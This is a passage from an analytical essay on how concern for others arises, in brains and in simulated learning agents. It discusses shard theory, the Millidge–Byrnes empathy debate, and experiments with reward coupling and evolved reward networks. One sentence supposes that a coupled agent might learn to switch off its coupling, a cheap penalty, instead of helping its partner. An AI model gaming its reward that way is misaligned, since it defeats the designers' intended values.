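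Turner and Pope use this to explain why people would wade into a pond to save a drowning child but may ignore children dying far away. People usually learn kindness by being kind to someone in front of them, so the learned tendency becomes active mostly in similar situations. The explanation is plausible, but evolution could explain the same pattern, since our ancestors could rarely help anyone far away.

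### Can genes refer to what a child hasn't learned yet?

Turner argues that the genome would have to work this indirectly because people have no receptor for being cheated. The genome can easily attach a reward to sugar, because taste receptors respond to sugar and their nerves follow much the same route in everybody. But noticing that a friend is being cheated requires concepts such as promises and ownership, which people have to learn.

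A person's genome is fixed before they learn concepts such as "friend" and "cheating", and the brain cells that store those concepts probably differ from one person to the next. The genome therefore can't contain an instruction to connect those particular cells to anger. If people reliably get angry when somebody cheats their friends, evolution must have produced this reaction in some other way, for example through rewards that are easier for the genome to specify.

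A related argument is that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections one at a time. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections. The argument isn't decisive, because a short set of instructions can produce a large and orderly structure, just as a knitting pattern doesn't describe every stitch separately.

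The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that shard theory is close to the old idea of the mind as a blank slate, and that behaviour genetics has refuted it. Political, religious and moral attitudes are all partly heritable, and genetic influence on many traits increases as people grow up. If genes only set up a few rewards and upbringing determined the rest, he would expect that influence to decrease. He also thinks Turner's argument would wrongly imply that hearts could not have evolved, since the genome has no access to the structure of a finished heart. Genes that happen to build a better heart become more common, and genes that build better motives could do the same.

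The comparison with hearts misses part of Turner's point, because a heart doesn't need a connection to something its owner won't learn about until age five. Selection can favour any gene that helps, but a gene that could make the right connection has to exist first.

Miller is right that genes influence people's values, but this is compatible with shard theory. Pope himself roughly guesses that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. For example, a girl who inherits a stronger dislike of the sound of crying might comfort other children more often, get more grateful smiles, make gentler friends and become a nurse. Her genes would have made her more caring without containing the idea of a patient. This indirect influence would also explain why heritability can increase with age, because people gradually get more freedom to choose situations that suit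 them.

Genes can change what animals like, as an experiment with foxes shows. In 1959 Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farm foxes in Siberia, selecting only those that reacted most calmly to people. Within a few decades, most of the cubs whined for human attention and licked their keepers' hands. Upbringing doesn't explain the change, since cubs of aggressive mothers stayed aggressive even when tame mothers raised them. The genes made people less frightening and more rewarding to be near, but they couldn't specify who a cub's keeper would be, so the cub had to learn that.

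Something like this is also the most likely explanation for humans, although the inborn part may be less crude than Turner and Pope suggest. Newborns prefer looking at normal faces to scrambled ones, and they may prefer some kinds of interaction between moving objects. These preferences guide learning long before a child understands what a person is. They could also solve part of Turner's problem, because a gene that can't specify "my mother" can still make a baby attend to a face-like pattern, and the face she sees will usually be her mother's. Nobody has yet found the exact signal that makes another person's suffering feel bad to a child, or shown whether there has to be one.

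## Does concern for others come free with a mind that can model others?

A child may need no special signal to develop concern for others. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that some concern is a side effect of how mammals learn. If he is right, evolution didn't have to add it, and other minds that learn in the same way could have some of it too. Steven Byrnes (2024), an AI safety researcher who mainly studies how brains learn, replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that this kind of concern would disappear almost as soon as it formed. Both pieces are online essays, not experiments, and Millidge calls his "pretty speculative".

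### From "I am hurt" to "he is hurt"

A brain has only a limited set of inborn reward signals, such as those for sweetness and pain, and no animal lives long enough to find out how rewarding every possible situation is. The brain's learned reward model has to estimate the reward of situations the animal hasn't experienced, as it did for the child outside the bakery, especially when the animal is planning.

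Millidge adds that a good world model reuses its ideas. A girl who learns what a burn is by touching a stove can use the same idea when her brother burns his hand. To keep the two cases completely separate, she would need two copies of every idea, one for herself and one for everyone else, which would take at least twice as much storage and experience. So "I am hurt" and "he is hurt" probably produce similar patterns in her brain.

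A reward model tends to give similar values to similar patterns. If a child's reward model has learned that "I am hurt" is bad, it also rates "he is hurt" as somewhat bad. She then has a motive to pull her brother away from the stove, even though her reward signal is entirely selfish, since only her own burns have ever caused her pain.

Modelling other people isn't enough to produce this motive. Millidge thinks any powerful world model will come to represent what others think and feel, because that greatly helps it predict what they will do. His example of a mind with this ability but no concern for others is AIXI, an imaginary agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI would understand people at least as well as the con artist understood the widower. But in Millidge's account, concern comes from guessing how rewarding a situation would be based on similar ones,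 and AIXI never has to guess because it can look up the reward for any situation.

### Testing the idea on animals and people

If Millidge is right, people should care more about those who resemble them, because the patterns in their brains will overlap more. People do tend to empathise more with members of their own group and with species more closely related to humans. But kin selection and reciprocity would also lead people to favour those like them, so this is only weak evidence that he is right.

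Millidge also expects nearly all mammals and birds to show some concern, because they combine inborn reward circuits with a large, general-purpose learning system. Rats fit this prediction fairly well. In one experiment he mentions, they stopped pulling a lever that gave them food when it also gave another rat a painful shock. Blue-headed macaws and young ravens, which hardly ever passed tokens to a neighbour, fit less well. Millidge could answer that evolution suppressed their concern, as he thinks it often does where concern would be a disadvantage. That may be true, but the theory is hard to test if helping counts as evidence of concern and not helping counts as evidence of suppressed concern.

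He also suggests that larger and more powerful brains may produce wider concern for others, but also finer distinctions between self and others. This doesn't obviously explain why shared childcare best predicted helping among Burkart's primates.

Millidge's prediction about psychopathy is more distinctive. If concern for others comes from ordinary reward learning, people who lack it should also have trouble learning from rewards and punishments that don't involve other people. He points to psychopaths' blunted emotions and difficulty learning from punishment. He also cites abnormal amygdalas, but that finding often fails to replicate.

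People often cite mirror neurons as evidence for this kind of theory. These are brain cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another animal do the same thing. Millidge thinks they are what one would expect in a world model that reuses its ideas. Byrnes considers many claims about them "pretty sketchy", but agrees that thinking about oneself and thinking about somebody else use some of the same cells. The cells don't settle the dispute, because a cell that responds to anyone's burned hand helps to represent the burn but doesn't determine whether the burn seems bad when the hand is somebody else's.

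### Tofu and feta

Tofu and feta look alike, and people eat both with a fork. A child who loves tofu might be pleased the first time she sees feta, but once she takes a bite, her opinion of it depends on how it tastes. Byrnes points out that adults don't go through life liking feta because they like tofu, despite these similarities.

He thinks the same applies to other people's experiences. If you eat tofu, you taste it and feel full. If your friend Ahmed eats it, you taste nothing and are still hungry. A world model that couldn't distinguish these situations would be useless, since you need to chew in one and not the other. And if the world model can distinguish them, the reward model can learn to assign them different values. Each time Ahmed eats and you get nothing, the reward model has predicted too much reward, and learning lowers the prediction.

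Byrnes grants that the spillover could happen briefly. A baby who likes hugs may well be pleased to see someone else get one, but Byrnes doubts that the effect would last five minutes, let alone a lifetime. He also grants that the overlap between the ideas is permanent, and he thinks evolution may have made use of it. But he denies that the overlap leads to lasting concern without some further mechanism.

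### A model with two numbers

A very small reward model shows how both of them could be right about different stages of learning. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a learner predicts its reward like this:

*predicted reward = a × (someone is comforted) + b × (it is me)*

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't. The learner starts with *a* and *b* at zero. After every event, it changes each number it used by a tenth of the difference between the reward it got and the reward it predicted.

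At first the learner experiences only its own comfort, which brings a reward of 1. The first time, it predicts 0, so *a* and *b* both rise to 0.1. The next time, it predicts 0.2, and both rise by another 0.08. They end up at 0.5 each, which add up to the correct prediction of 1. Because all the comfort so far has been its own, the learner can't tell whether the reward depends on the comfort or on whose comfort it is, and it splits the credit equally. If it now sees somebody else being comforted, it predicts a reward of 0.5, which is Millidge's spillover.

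Next, the learner sees others comforted as often as it is comforted itself, but gets nothing when others are comforted. Now *a* falls and *b* rises. After ten events of each kind, *a* is about 0.26, and after 50 it is about 0.05. Eventually *a* reaches 0 and *b* reaches 1, as Byrnes would expect.

| What the learner experiences | *a* | *b* | Value it puts on another's comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own comfort, which brings 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
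| Others' comfort too, which brings 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Others' comfort too, which reliably brings 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Others' comfort too, but it learns nothing from it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model also illustrates Millidge's point about similarity. If "it is me" counts as 2 instead of 1, which makes the learner's own case more distinct, *a* settles at only about 0.33 in the first stage. But however similar the two cases are, *a* still falls to 0 if others' comfort brings the learner nothing and the learner can tell the cases apart.

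A learner that couldn't tell its own experiences from other people's would stay concerned for others. Without the second bracket, and with equal numbers of both events, *a* would hover around 0.5 forever. But the learner would also value its own comfort at 0.5, and someone else's dinner would satisfy it as much as its own. When Byrnes first raised his objection, in a comment on Millidge's essay, he considered whether the brain might keep information about whose experience is whose out of its reward model, and thought this would be difficult to arrange.

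### Flinching and helping

Adults still wince when they see somebody get punched in the stomach, although seeing a punch has never hurt their own stomachs. If learning removes spillover, it should have removed this wince too.

Byrnes answers that a needless wince does little harm. If a sudden movement has a 2% chance of being followed by a blow, it makes sense to tense up every time, because being ready once is worth 50 needless winces. The brain should therefore learn only slowly from needless winces. Most people also rarely see a real punch up close, so they get little practice at staying relaxed. Helping somebody, by contrast, can take hours or a lot of money, and Byrnes thinks the brain devotes far more of its cells to judging whether a plan is good than to judging whether to wince.

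This seems a good reply, and it fits the distinction between affective empathy and moral motivation. Someone who never helps anyone could still share some of other people's feelings as a low-effort reflex.

Millidge didn't really dispute that learning would weaken the spillover. In the discussion below his essay, he said that people do lose a lot of empathy with age and experience. He suggested that where they keep it, another part of the brain may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and then supply a real reward or punishment. On this account, the brain could turn the spillover into either sympathy or pleasure in an enemy's misfortune.

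He thinks the brain has to learn some of this control, because genes can't specify in advance who a person's enemies will be. He cites a study that recorded the brain activity of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian Arab teenagers. Both groups first responded to the suffering of people on either side, but later in the same recording their brains reduced the response to the other side and increased the response to their own. An early response to everybody would be expected if concern arises automatically and the brain restricts it afterwards, but an inborn reaction to any human being would produce the same result.

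By this point Byrnes and Millidge nearly agree. Byrnes had asked for a specific mechanism that stops the learning process from removing concern, and Millidge proposed one but didn't explain how it would work. Millidge also accepted that strong enough training would probably remove the spillover from an AI system. He still hopes designers could use the spillover as a starting point, by catching it early and rewarding the system for it.

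### Where a lasting reward could come from

In the two-number model, concern lasts if other people's comfort reliably benefits the learner, as with the 0.3 in the table. An inborn social reward could provide this benefit. In Scientific American's *The Evolution and Cultivation of Compassion for the Dark Side*, the psychologist Paul Gilbert describes how such a reward might have evolved. Animals that care for their young need to notice distress and want to relieve it, and the same mechanisms later evolved to serve friends and strangers too.

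The other possible source of concern for others is the experience of benefiting when they do well. A small child eats better and gets more hugs when her parents are well and happy. One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that in a very social species whose young can't look after themselves, this might be enough to make others' happiness seem good. Zhang and Hackel's experiments with the cartoon character give the idea some support.

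Byrnes doubts that self-interest in childhood could explain much adult kindness. As a boy he had good reason not to drive, but when he was old enough he started driving without feeling that it was wrong. Similarly, we should expect children who are nice to their parents because it benefits them to stop when they can support themselves. He adds that teenagers often stop caring about their parents' happiness while caring is still very much in their interest.

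Matthew Barnett, another participant in the discussion, thinks people turn some of these lessons into moral principles. They learn that hurting others rarely benefits them and come to believe that it is wrong, which is why they don't betray one another as soon as circumstances change. Byrnes replies that using a bookmark and wearing shoes that fit are usually good ideas too, but nobody thinks of them as moral rules. Barnett agrees that people turn only some useful habits into moral rules, and suggests that these are the ones they are taught to see in moral terms. This doesn't explain why moral teaching has such a hold on people, which Byrnes thinks is due to something inborn.

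In the toy model, *a* falls back to 0 if others' comfort stops bringing reward. The decline might be slow, since a learned want can outlast the reason for it, as it did in Rigoli's example of the rats and the sugar water. But a cleverer learner would also notice whose comfort brings reward. Suppose it has a third number for whether a person can help the learner, and only such people's comfort brings a reward of 0.3. Then the third number settles at 0.3 and *a* falls to 0. The learner cares about its neighbours but not about children in Darfur. Many people do help strangers who can't repay them, so a history of rewarded kindness probably isn't enough to explain concern for others, at least in them.

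### Spiders, bosses and friends

An inborn reward for other people's welfare raises the problem Turner described, since genes can't refer directly to ideas a child hasn't learned yet. Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), which is easiest to follow starting with spiders.

He thinks the brainstem has a crude inborn detector for things that skitter. When a spider sets it off, it makes you jittery and draws your attention to the spider. Meanwhile, a learning circuit learns to make you jittery when you later have thoughts like the ones you are having now. The shift of attention is essential, because if you had kept daydreaming about Taylor Swift, you might have learned to fear her instead. After a few spiders, you feel jittery when someone tells you there is one behind you, even though you can't see it. Your fear is now attached to the idea of a spider,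 which you had to learn, although your genes specified only a type of movement.

Byrnes thinks people also have inborn detectors for faces, voices and the way humans move. These trigger a signal that roughly means "I am thinking of a person", which can later come on when the person isn't there. He also thinks the signal makes the brain stop attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. Suppose you turn to your colleague Zoe, who looks tense. The part of your brain that usually represents your own feelings briefly stops tracking your body, so it represents a feeling that fits what you see, which is tension. A circuit that has learned to recognise your own tension then responds to Zoe's.

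That circuit learns only when you are attending to your own body, so nothing corrects its response to Zoe, just as nothing corrects the learner's 0.5 in the last row of the table. Other inborn circuits can then use the response. If Zoe is a friend, they produce a real punishment signal when she seems unhappy and a real reward signal when she cheers up. If she is an enemy, they produce the reward signal when she seems unhappy. The effect is stronger when more is at stake, so your boss's mood affects you more than your neighbour's, even if you like them equally.

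Because these rewards are real, further learning doesn't remove the desires they create. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes explains this with the spider again. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, you would learn to close your eyes. Since the thought of a nearby spider also feels bad, you keep wanting the spider gone. Similarly, the thought of a friend in hospital can feel bad each time you have it, even if she is in another country.

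He sorts the rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| You see them as a friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to think well of you |
| You see them as an enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight with them |

In this account, sympathy and the wish for approval come from the same circuit. It responds strongly when somebody looks you in the eye, and someone doing that is usually thinking about you. If they seem pleased then, you learn to want them to be pleased with *you*.

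### Approval and norms

Byrnes uses approval to explain why people follow norms. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he argues that people get a little of the reward of approval by imagining how they would look to somebody they admire. He guesses that a typical person may do this 10,000 times a day without noticing. Someone who returns a lost wallet on an empty street may get this reward even if nobody ever finds out. The same drive could explain why Jason Dana's players gave up a dollar to leave unnoticed.

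Darwin also gave public opinion a large part in conscience, and Byrnes's version has the same uncomfortable implication as the bee-people. The drive for approval makes people want whatever their friends and heroes admire. Byrnes thinks that if the people he respected thought genocide was awesome, he probably would too. Other drives, such as sympathy and the dislike of pain, push norms toward kindness, but only weakly.

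Someone whose honesty comes from approval can still be moral, depending on what she wants. In Byrnes's terms, a desire is a learned idea that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. A woman who returns a lost wallet because honesty seems good to her, without thinking about her reputation, is following a moral norm for its own sake, even though the reward explains how she came to want to be honest. Her honesty could still be fragile, because Byrnes also thinks that a desire fades if it stops predicting reward. If she moved to a place where everyone she admired laughed at honest people, she might gradually stop wanting to be honest.

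Sympathy has a different weakness. If a friend's suffering makes you feel bad, you can stop the feeling by helping or by thinking about something else. Byrnes says that people often turn their attention elsewhere, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant or actually fine. He finds it more puzzling that they ever keep paying attention to the suffering. He thinks they do so partly because anxiety holds their attention, and partly because they enjoy imagining themselves as the kind of person others would admire for being compassionate.

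Batson's study with coloured words poses a problem for the second part of this explanation because, among the people who felt concern, the more helpful ones showed no sign of thinking about pride. Byrnes could reply that the moments of imagined approval are too brief for such a test to detect. That may be true, but then the experiment can't support his explanation either.

### What the neuroscience supports

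Byrnes says that he becomes less confident as his account goes on, and the evidence also gets weaker. He is most sure of the general division between brain areas that learn from scratch and older areas, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supply inborn reactions and rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this a "remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature". Inborn reactions to members of one's own species are also well established, since almost all animals mate, fight or care for young in ways they don't have to learn.

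There is far less evidence for the circuit that is supposed to produce sympathy. Byrnes doesn't know where the "person" signal is, but his best guess is the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus. Mouse research from Weizhe Hong's laboratory has since pointed to the same area. This is encouraging, but the area is involved in so many kinds of social behaviour that it was a fairly safe guess. Byrnes says in a comment on *Social drives 2* that the cells that register whether someone is a friend or an enemy are "not yet known to science".

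The behaviour of rats doesn't show that the circuit exists, either. Byrnes cites a 2014 experiment in which rats freed only the trapped rats they were friendly towards, as his account would predict. But he admits that there may be a simpler explanation, such as that contented rats squeak in a certain way and other rats have an inborn liking for the sound. He also looked for evidence that rats go out of their way to make their enemies suffer, but found none.

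The switch between friend and enemy may be too simple to describe humans. A reader of *Social drives 1* objected that people can feel real compassion for a wounded enemy soldier and still want his side to lose. Byrnes suggested to another reader that the same person can seem like a friend one moment and an enemy the next, depending on what you are paying attention to. That could be true of the soldier, since his wound may be easier to notice than his uniform. But letting the switch depend on attention also makes the theory harder to refute, unless someone can measure the switch independently of how people behave.

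The 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is still a preprint, and Byrnes writes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that his "armchair hypothesizing" needs experimental data. He seems to be right that spillover alone can't explain lasting concern, because that argument assumes only a learner that can tell itself from others and notice what it gets. His explanation of what makes concern last is much less certain.

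Researchers could start by tracing where the brain's inborn face detectors send their signals, as Byrnes proposes, and looking for cells that also respond when an animal hears or smells a companion. If they found such cells in rats, they could silence them and watch how a rat responds to a trapped cagemate. If Byrnes is right, the rat should still know how to open the door but lose much of its interest in doing so. If the spillover Millidge described is enough by itself, the rat should keep most of that interest.

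## Have simulated agents come to help one another without being told to?

Researchers can come much closer to knowing a simulated agent's goals than a rat's, because the agent's reward signal is a few lines of code that somebody wrote. They can also change one of those lines and rerun the experiment with everything else the same. But an agent whose reward already includes its partner's welfare will probably help its partner, so seeing it help isn't very surprising. What such experiments show depends on how much the researchers built in and how much they left to learning or selection.

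### An agent with food and an agent without

Living bodies have to keep their energy, temperature and other conditions within certain limits, a process biologists call homeostasis. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave simulated agents a simple version of this need by rewarding them when their energy moved closer to a set level and punishing them when it moved away.

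Their simplest environment imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and decides at every step whether to eat it or pass it to the other agent, the Partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. An agent with high energy that doesn't eat has a 10% chance at each step of dropping to low, and then stays low until it gets food. If either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row, the run ends.

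Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor 20 times under each of four conditions. In two of the conditions, they coupled the agents by adding half of the Partner's energy deficit to the Possessor's own.

| Condition | Possessor observes the Partner's energy | Partner's energy affects the Possessor's reward | Did the Possessor learn to share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | No |
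| Affective | No | Yes | Yes, often when the Partner didn't need food |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Yes, and more selectively when the Partner's energy was low |

The formula that Yoshida and Man used explains most of this. It gives low energy a deficit of about 3.00 and high energy a deficit of about 0.05, so feeding a hungry agent removes about 2.94. A well-fed Possessor that passes food instead of eating it runs a 10% risk of becoming hungry, an expected loss of about 0.29. An uncoupled Possessor gains nothing in return, but a coupled one that feeds a hungry Partner removes half of the 2.94, or 1.47, from its combined deficit.

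Yoshida and Man show that eating is always best for an uncoupled Possessor, whatever it knows about the Partner, so observing the Partner could not be enough to produce helping here. The cognitive condition clearly illustrates the con artist's psychology, but the researchers could have worked out the result by hand.

Agents had more to learn in the two other environments. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to the Partner at the other end. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and each had a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it. Coupled agents learned to collect food and bring it to a stranded partner. Uncoupled agents didn't, even though either might later have needed rescuing.

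Nobody programmed the agent to fetch and carry, but its reward gave it a reason to do so from the start. This matches the case in the previous section's two-number model where another's comfort reliably brings a reward. The experiment is a poor test of Millidge's idea that an agent's concern extends from itself to others, because the network received the Partner's energy through a separate input and had little need to reuse what it had learned about itself. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025) does report shared patterns for self and other in small networks, but those networks were trained on a game designed to promote cooperation.

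It is also unclear whether the coupled Possessor's motive resembles concern or personal distress. Batson told the two apart by letting people walk away from Elaine. Yoshida and Man's Possessor could not escape this way, because the Partner's hunger affected it wherever it went. If it could have switched the coupling off for a small penalty, it might well have learned to do that instead of carrying food.

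### Reading a partner's expression

In those runs, the program used the Partner's exact energy level. Animals have to rely on faces, postures and sounds, so Yoshida and Man also gave each agent an "expression", five numbers that a fixed formula computed from its energy. Both agents had the same formula. The Possessor used its own energy and expression to train a decoder that worked backwards from expression to energy. It then applied this decoder to the Partner's expression.

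This is similar to how Byrnes thinks you read your tense colleague Zoe. The table shows the average number of steps the pair survived in the row of squares. Where there are two figures, one is for a Possessor that observed the raw expression and the other is for a Possessor that observed the decoded energy.

| | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the Partner, no coupling | 356 or 342 | 368 or 295 |
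| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 or 2,812 | 1,125 or 1,182 |

An agent that starts at the set level and never eats lasts about 333 steps in this environment, so the uncoupled Possessors were apparently letting their Partners starve. Coupled Possessors kept both agents alive for much longer. Training the decoder clearly helped when the Possessor could also observe the Partner. With coupling alone, the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

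Even agents with an untrained decoder, which is just a random formula, helped. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and didn't see it in the simpler environment. A random formula still gives a different output when the Partner's energy changes, so in some runs feeding the Partner may have happened to bring the output closer to the set level. If so, these agents helped because the decoder's error happened to favor feeding the Partner.

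The trained decoder works because the two agents express hunger in the same way. If the Partner looked content when it was starving, the Possessor would misread its state, and nothing in the decoder's training would correct the mistake.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an earlier program in which an agent imagined itself in another's place. The program simulated a robot sharing a room with a cat. When they collided, their positions determined which one was harmed. The robot learned from its own experience how good each situation was for it. To estimate how good the cat's situation was, it swapped their positions in its representation of the room and applied the same standards. A "selfishness" setting determined how much that estimate counted.

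Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and didn't survive as well, since harming the cat removed the only danger in the room. They eventually learned to survive without harming it. This is fairly close to the case of the child who applies her learned reward model to her brother's lost biscuit. But Bussmann and his colleagues wrote the swap into the program and chose how much weight to give it, and Millidge hopes a brain would do both by itself.

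### Letting evolution choose the reward

Wang, Hughes and colleagues let selection determine how much weight agents gave to others in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018). Their agents played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, and cleaning brings no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only where some are left nearby, so a group that picks as fast as possible soon runs out.

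Each agent learned from the sum of two rewards. One came from its own apples. The other came from a small "reward network", which took in how well each of the five players had recently done and produced an extra reward or punishment. Over many games, the researchers copied the more successful reward networks with small random changes, leaving selection to determine whether others' success would be rewarding, punishing or neutral.

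The result depended on who played with whom, and on whose apples counted as success.

| How the researchers ran selection | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No reward network | Total reward fell to about 0 | About 400, the result of picking as fast as possible |
| Each agent has its own network, random groups | No better | Moderately better |
| Each agent has its own network, cooperators play with cooperators | Very good | Very good |
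| All five players share a network, selected for the group's total | Very good | Very good |

Random groups failed because of free riders, as evolutionary theory predicts. An agent that gets an internal reward when others eat leaves to clean, so it ends up with fewer apples than the four that stay in the orchard.

Grouping agents by their recent cooperativeness fixed this, because the benefits of cleaning then went to other cleaners. But grouping worked only with reward networks. Without them, agents did as badly as before, presumably because hardly any learned to clean, so there were few cleaners to group together.

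Sharing a reward network among all five players worked even in random groups, because everyone in a game had the same one and no player could exploit others with a more generous network. In Hamilton's rule, the players' relatedness for that trait was 1, as it is between identical twins. The agents did not share the networks that chose their actions, and they still competed for their own apples. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared reward network could stand for a cultural norm, which spreads when the groups that hold it do well.

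Different networks evolved in the two games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. Agents in Harvest seemed to need something more complicated, perhaps because they also had to stop others from taking too much. Selection therefore produced something like goodwill in Cleanup and something closer to fairness or vigilance in Harvest, although it is risky to infer motives from a handful of numbers.

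This is the best evidence among these experiments that a motive to benefit others can arise without anyone writing it in. But the setup made this much easier by giving the agents perfect information about one another's rewards, so selection only had to find the right weights on that information. Human genes have no direct access to such information, as Turner argued.

### Setting the amount of concern

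Researchers have also taken simpler routes to cooperation. In *The Imitation Game*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) built agents that reciprocate, which led selfish agents learning alongside them to cooperate too. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes a common method called "altruism", in which the programmer mixes an agent's own reward with the group's average. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) instead estimates each agent's concern for others from its behaviour, on a scale from −1 (it values harming them) to 1 (it values them as much as itself). It assumes that an agent is equally concerned for everyone it deals with, which is rarely true of people.

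Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, examine what such a number does. Active inference is a theory in which agents act to bring about the observations they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. In this study, that mostly means choosing the action with the best expected payoff, calculated as:

*value of an action = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × partner's payoff*

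The agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The researchers fix λ, the weight on the partner's payoff, before the game starts.

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 × (1 − λ), so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.2. An agent with a λ of 0.3 should therefore cooperate with a partner that defects and defect against a partner that cooperates. This is strange moral behavior, but it follows from the payoffs, because the agent gives up less by helping a defector than by helping a cooperator, and the defector gains more from the help.

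In the simulations, which include some randomness, cooperation rose steeply as λ increased. When both agents had a λ of 0.3, they both cooperated in about 20% of rounds. This rose to 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7.

Albarracin and colleagues distinguish predicting what a partner will do from giving any weight to what happens to it. To separate the two, they compared three kinds of agents. The first kind had a λ of 0 and predicted their partner in a simple, fixed way. The second also had a λ of 0 but learned about their partner as they played. The third learned in the same way but had a λ of 0.6. Pairs of the first kind and pairs of the second practically never cooperated, while in pairs of the third kind both agents cooperated in 95% of rounds.

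As with the uncoupled Possessor, the payoffs guaranteed much of this result. These agents looked only one round ahead, and defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round, so a selfish agent had no reason to cooperate, whatever it predicted. However, against a partner that copied its last move, an agent with a λ of 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when it planned one round ahead and 95% when it planned two. Its concern was the same in both cases, but planning two rounds ahead let it predict that cooperating would benefit it. Better foresight can therefore produce a lot of prosocial behaviour without any increase in moral motivation.

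An agent whose concern for others never varies is also easy to exploit. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with a λ of 0.6 predicted the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway. It got nothing each round, while its partner got 5. If selection had acted on these payoffs, it would have removed such agents wherever they often met selfish ones, as it did in Wang's random groups. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that their model can show "what other-regarding valuation does but not where it comes from".

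### Hunter-gatherers played by language models

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, replaced such simple agents with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from human writing. The models played hunter-gatherers who could collect plants, hunt together, talk, share food, rob, fight and have children. Each run began with eight agents, two of each of four moral types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, though they still had children. Kin-focused agents also cared about their families, reciprocal agents about those who cared in return, and universal agents about everyone.

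The researchers ran the simulation 20 times and recorded which types still had living members at step 80. More than one type could survive.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible moral types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

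Universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs and selfish ones in 4, so caring widely seems to have been an advantage overall. The finer conclusions are less certain because each setting had only four runs, and a single different outcome could change the order. Zhou and colleagues report that selfishness did badly in every setting, but with plentiful food the selfish type survived as often as the reciprocal one, and in two other settings it did better than the kin-focused type. They also suggest that universal kindness does best when it is hard to judge others. That fits the runs with hidden types, but reciprocal agents did better when there was less time to talk.

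Even a thousand runs wouldn't show how moral dispositions first arise, because the researchers wrote each agent's moral type into its instructions from the start. Part of the program then checked that the agent's plans matched its type. Children inherited their parents' type unchanged, so a selfish family could die out but never become kinder. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that individual agents were following instructions and that only the success of each type was left to emerge.

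A deeper problem with using language models to study the origins of morality is that they learn from human writing. That writing is full of generous heroes, cheats who get caught and arguments about the benefits of cooperation, and it includes the evolutionary theories that the simulation is meant to examine. When food was scarce, for instance, some selfish agents attacked one another, reasoning that other selfish agents would never share and were dangerous rivals. This could be a real consequence of selfishness in a hard environment, or the agents could be copying what selfish characters do in many stories, and the simulation provides no way to tell which.

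Zhou and colleagues repeated the first setting with two other language models, and kin-focused agents again did best. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one model, but all three models learned from human writing, so the contamination remains. A clean test of whether morality can arise without human influence would need agents that had never been exposed to it. Wang's agents had no such exposure, but they can do little except pick apples, clean, and fine one another.

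### Who did the designing?

Coupling belongs at the top of the scale from the opening section, with the heating controller whose values a programmer wrote in directly. So do λ, the robot's selfishness setting and the moral types in the hunter-gatherers' instructions. What emerged in those experiments was a way of acting on a value, such as carrying food to a stranded partner, or the survival of one value over another.

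The coupling rewarded the agent directly for its partner's welfare, so the designers supplied the moral value. Every learning agent needs some reward, but that reward doesn't have to be a moral value. The coupling could have rewarded something simpler, such as the sight of a contented face, and the agent might have come to value its partner's welfare from there. Yoshida and Man's decoder is a step in this direction, but they still specified that the number it produced should count as the Partner's need.

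Wang's shared reward networks belong further down, with the farmer who breeds from whichever dogs lose the fewest lambs. The researchers selected for an outcome without specifying a motive. But they chose the group's total reward as that outcome because they wanted cooperation, so they did design the selection scheme, though not the values it produced.

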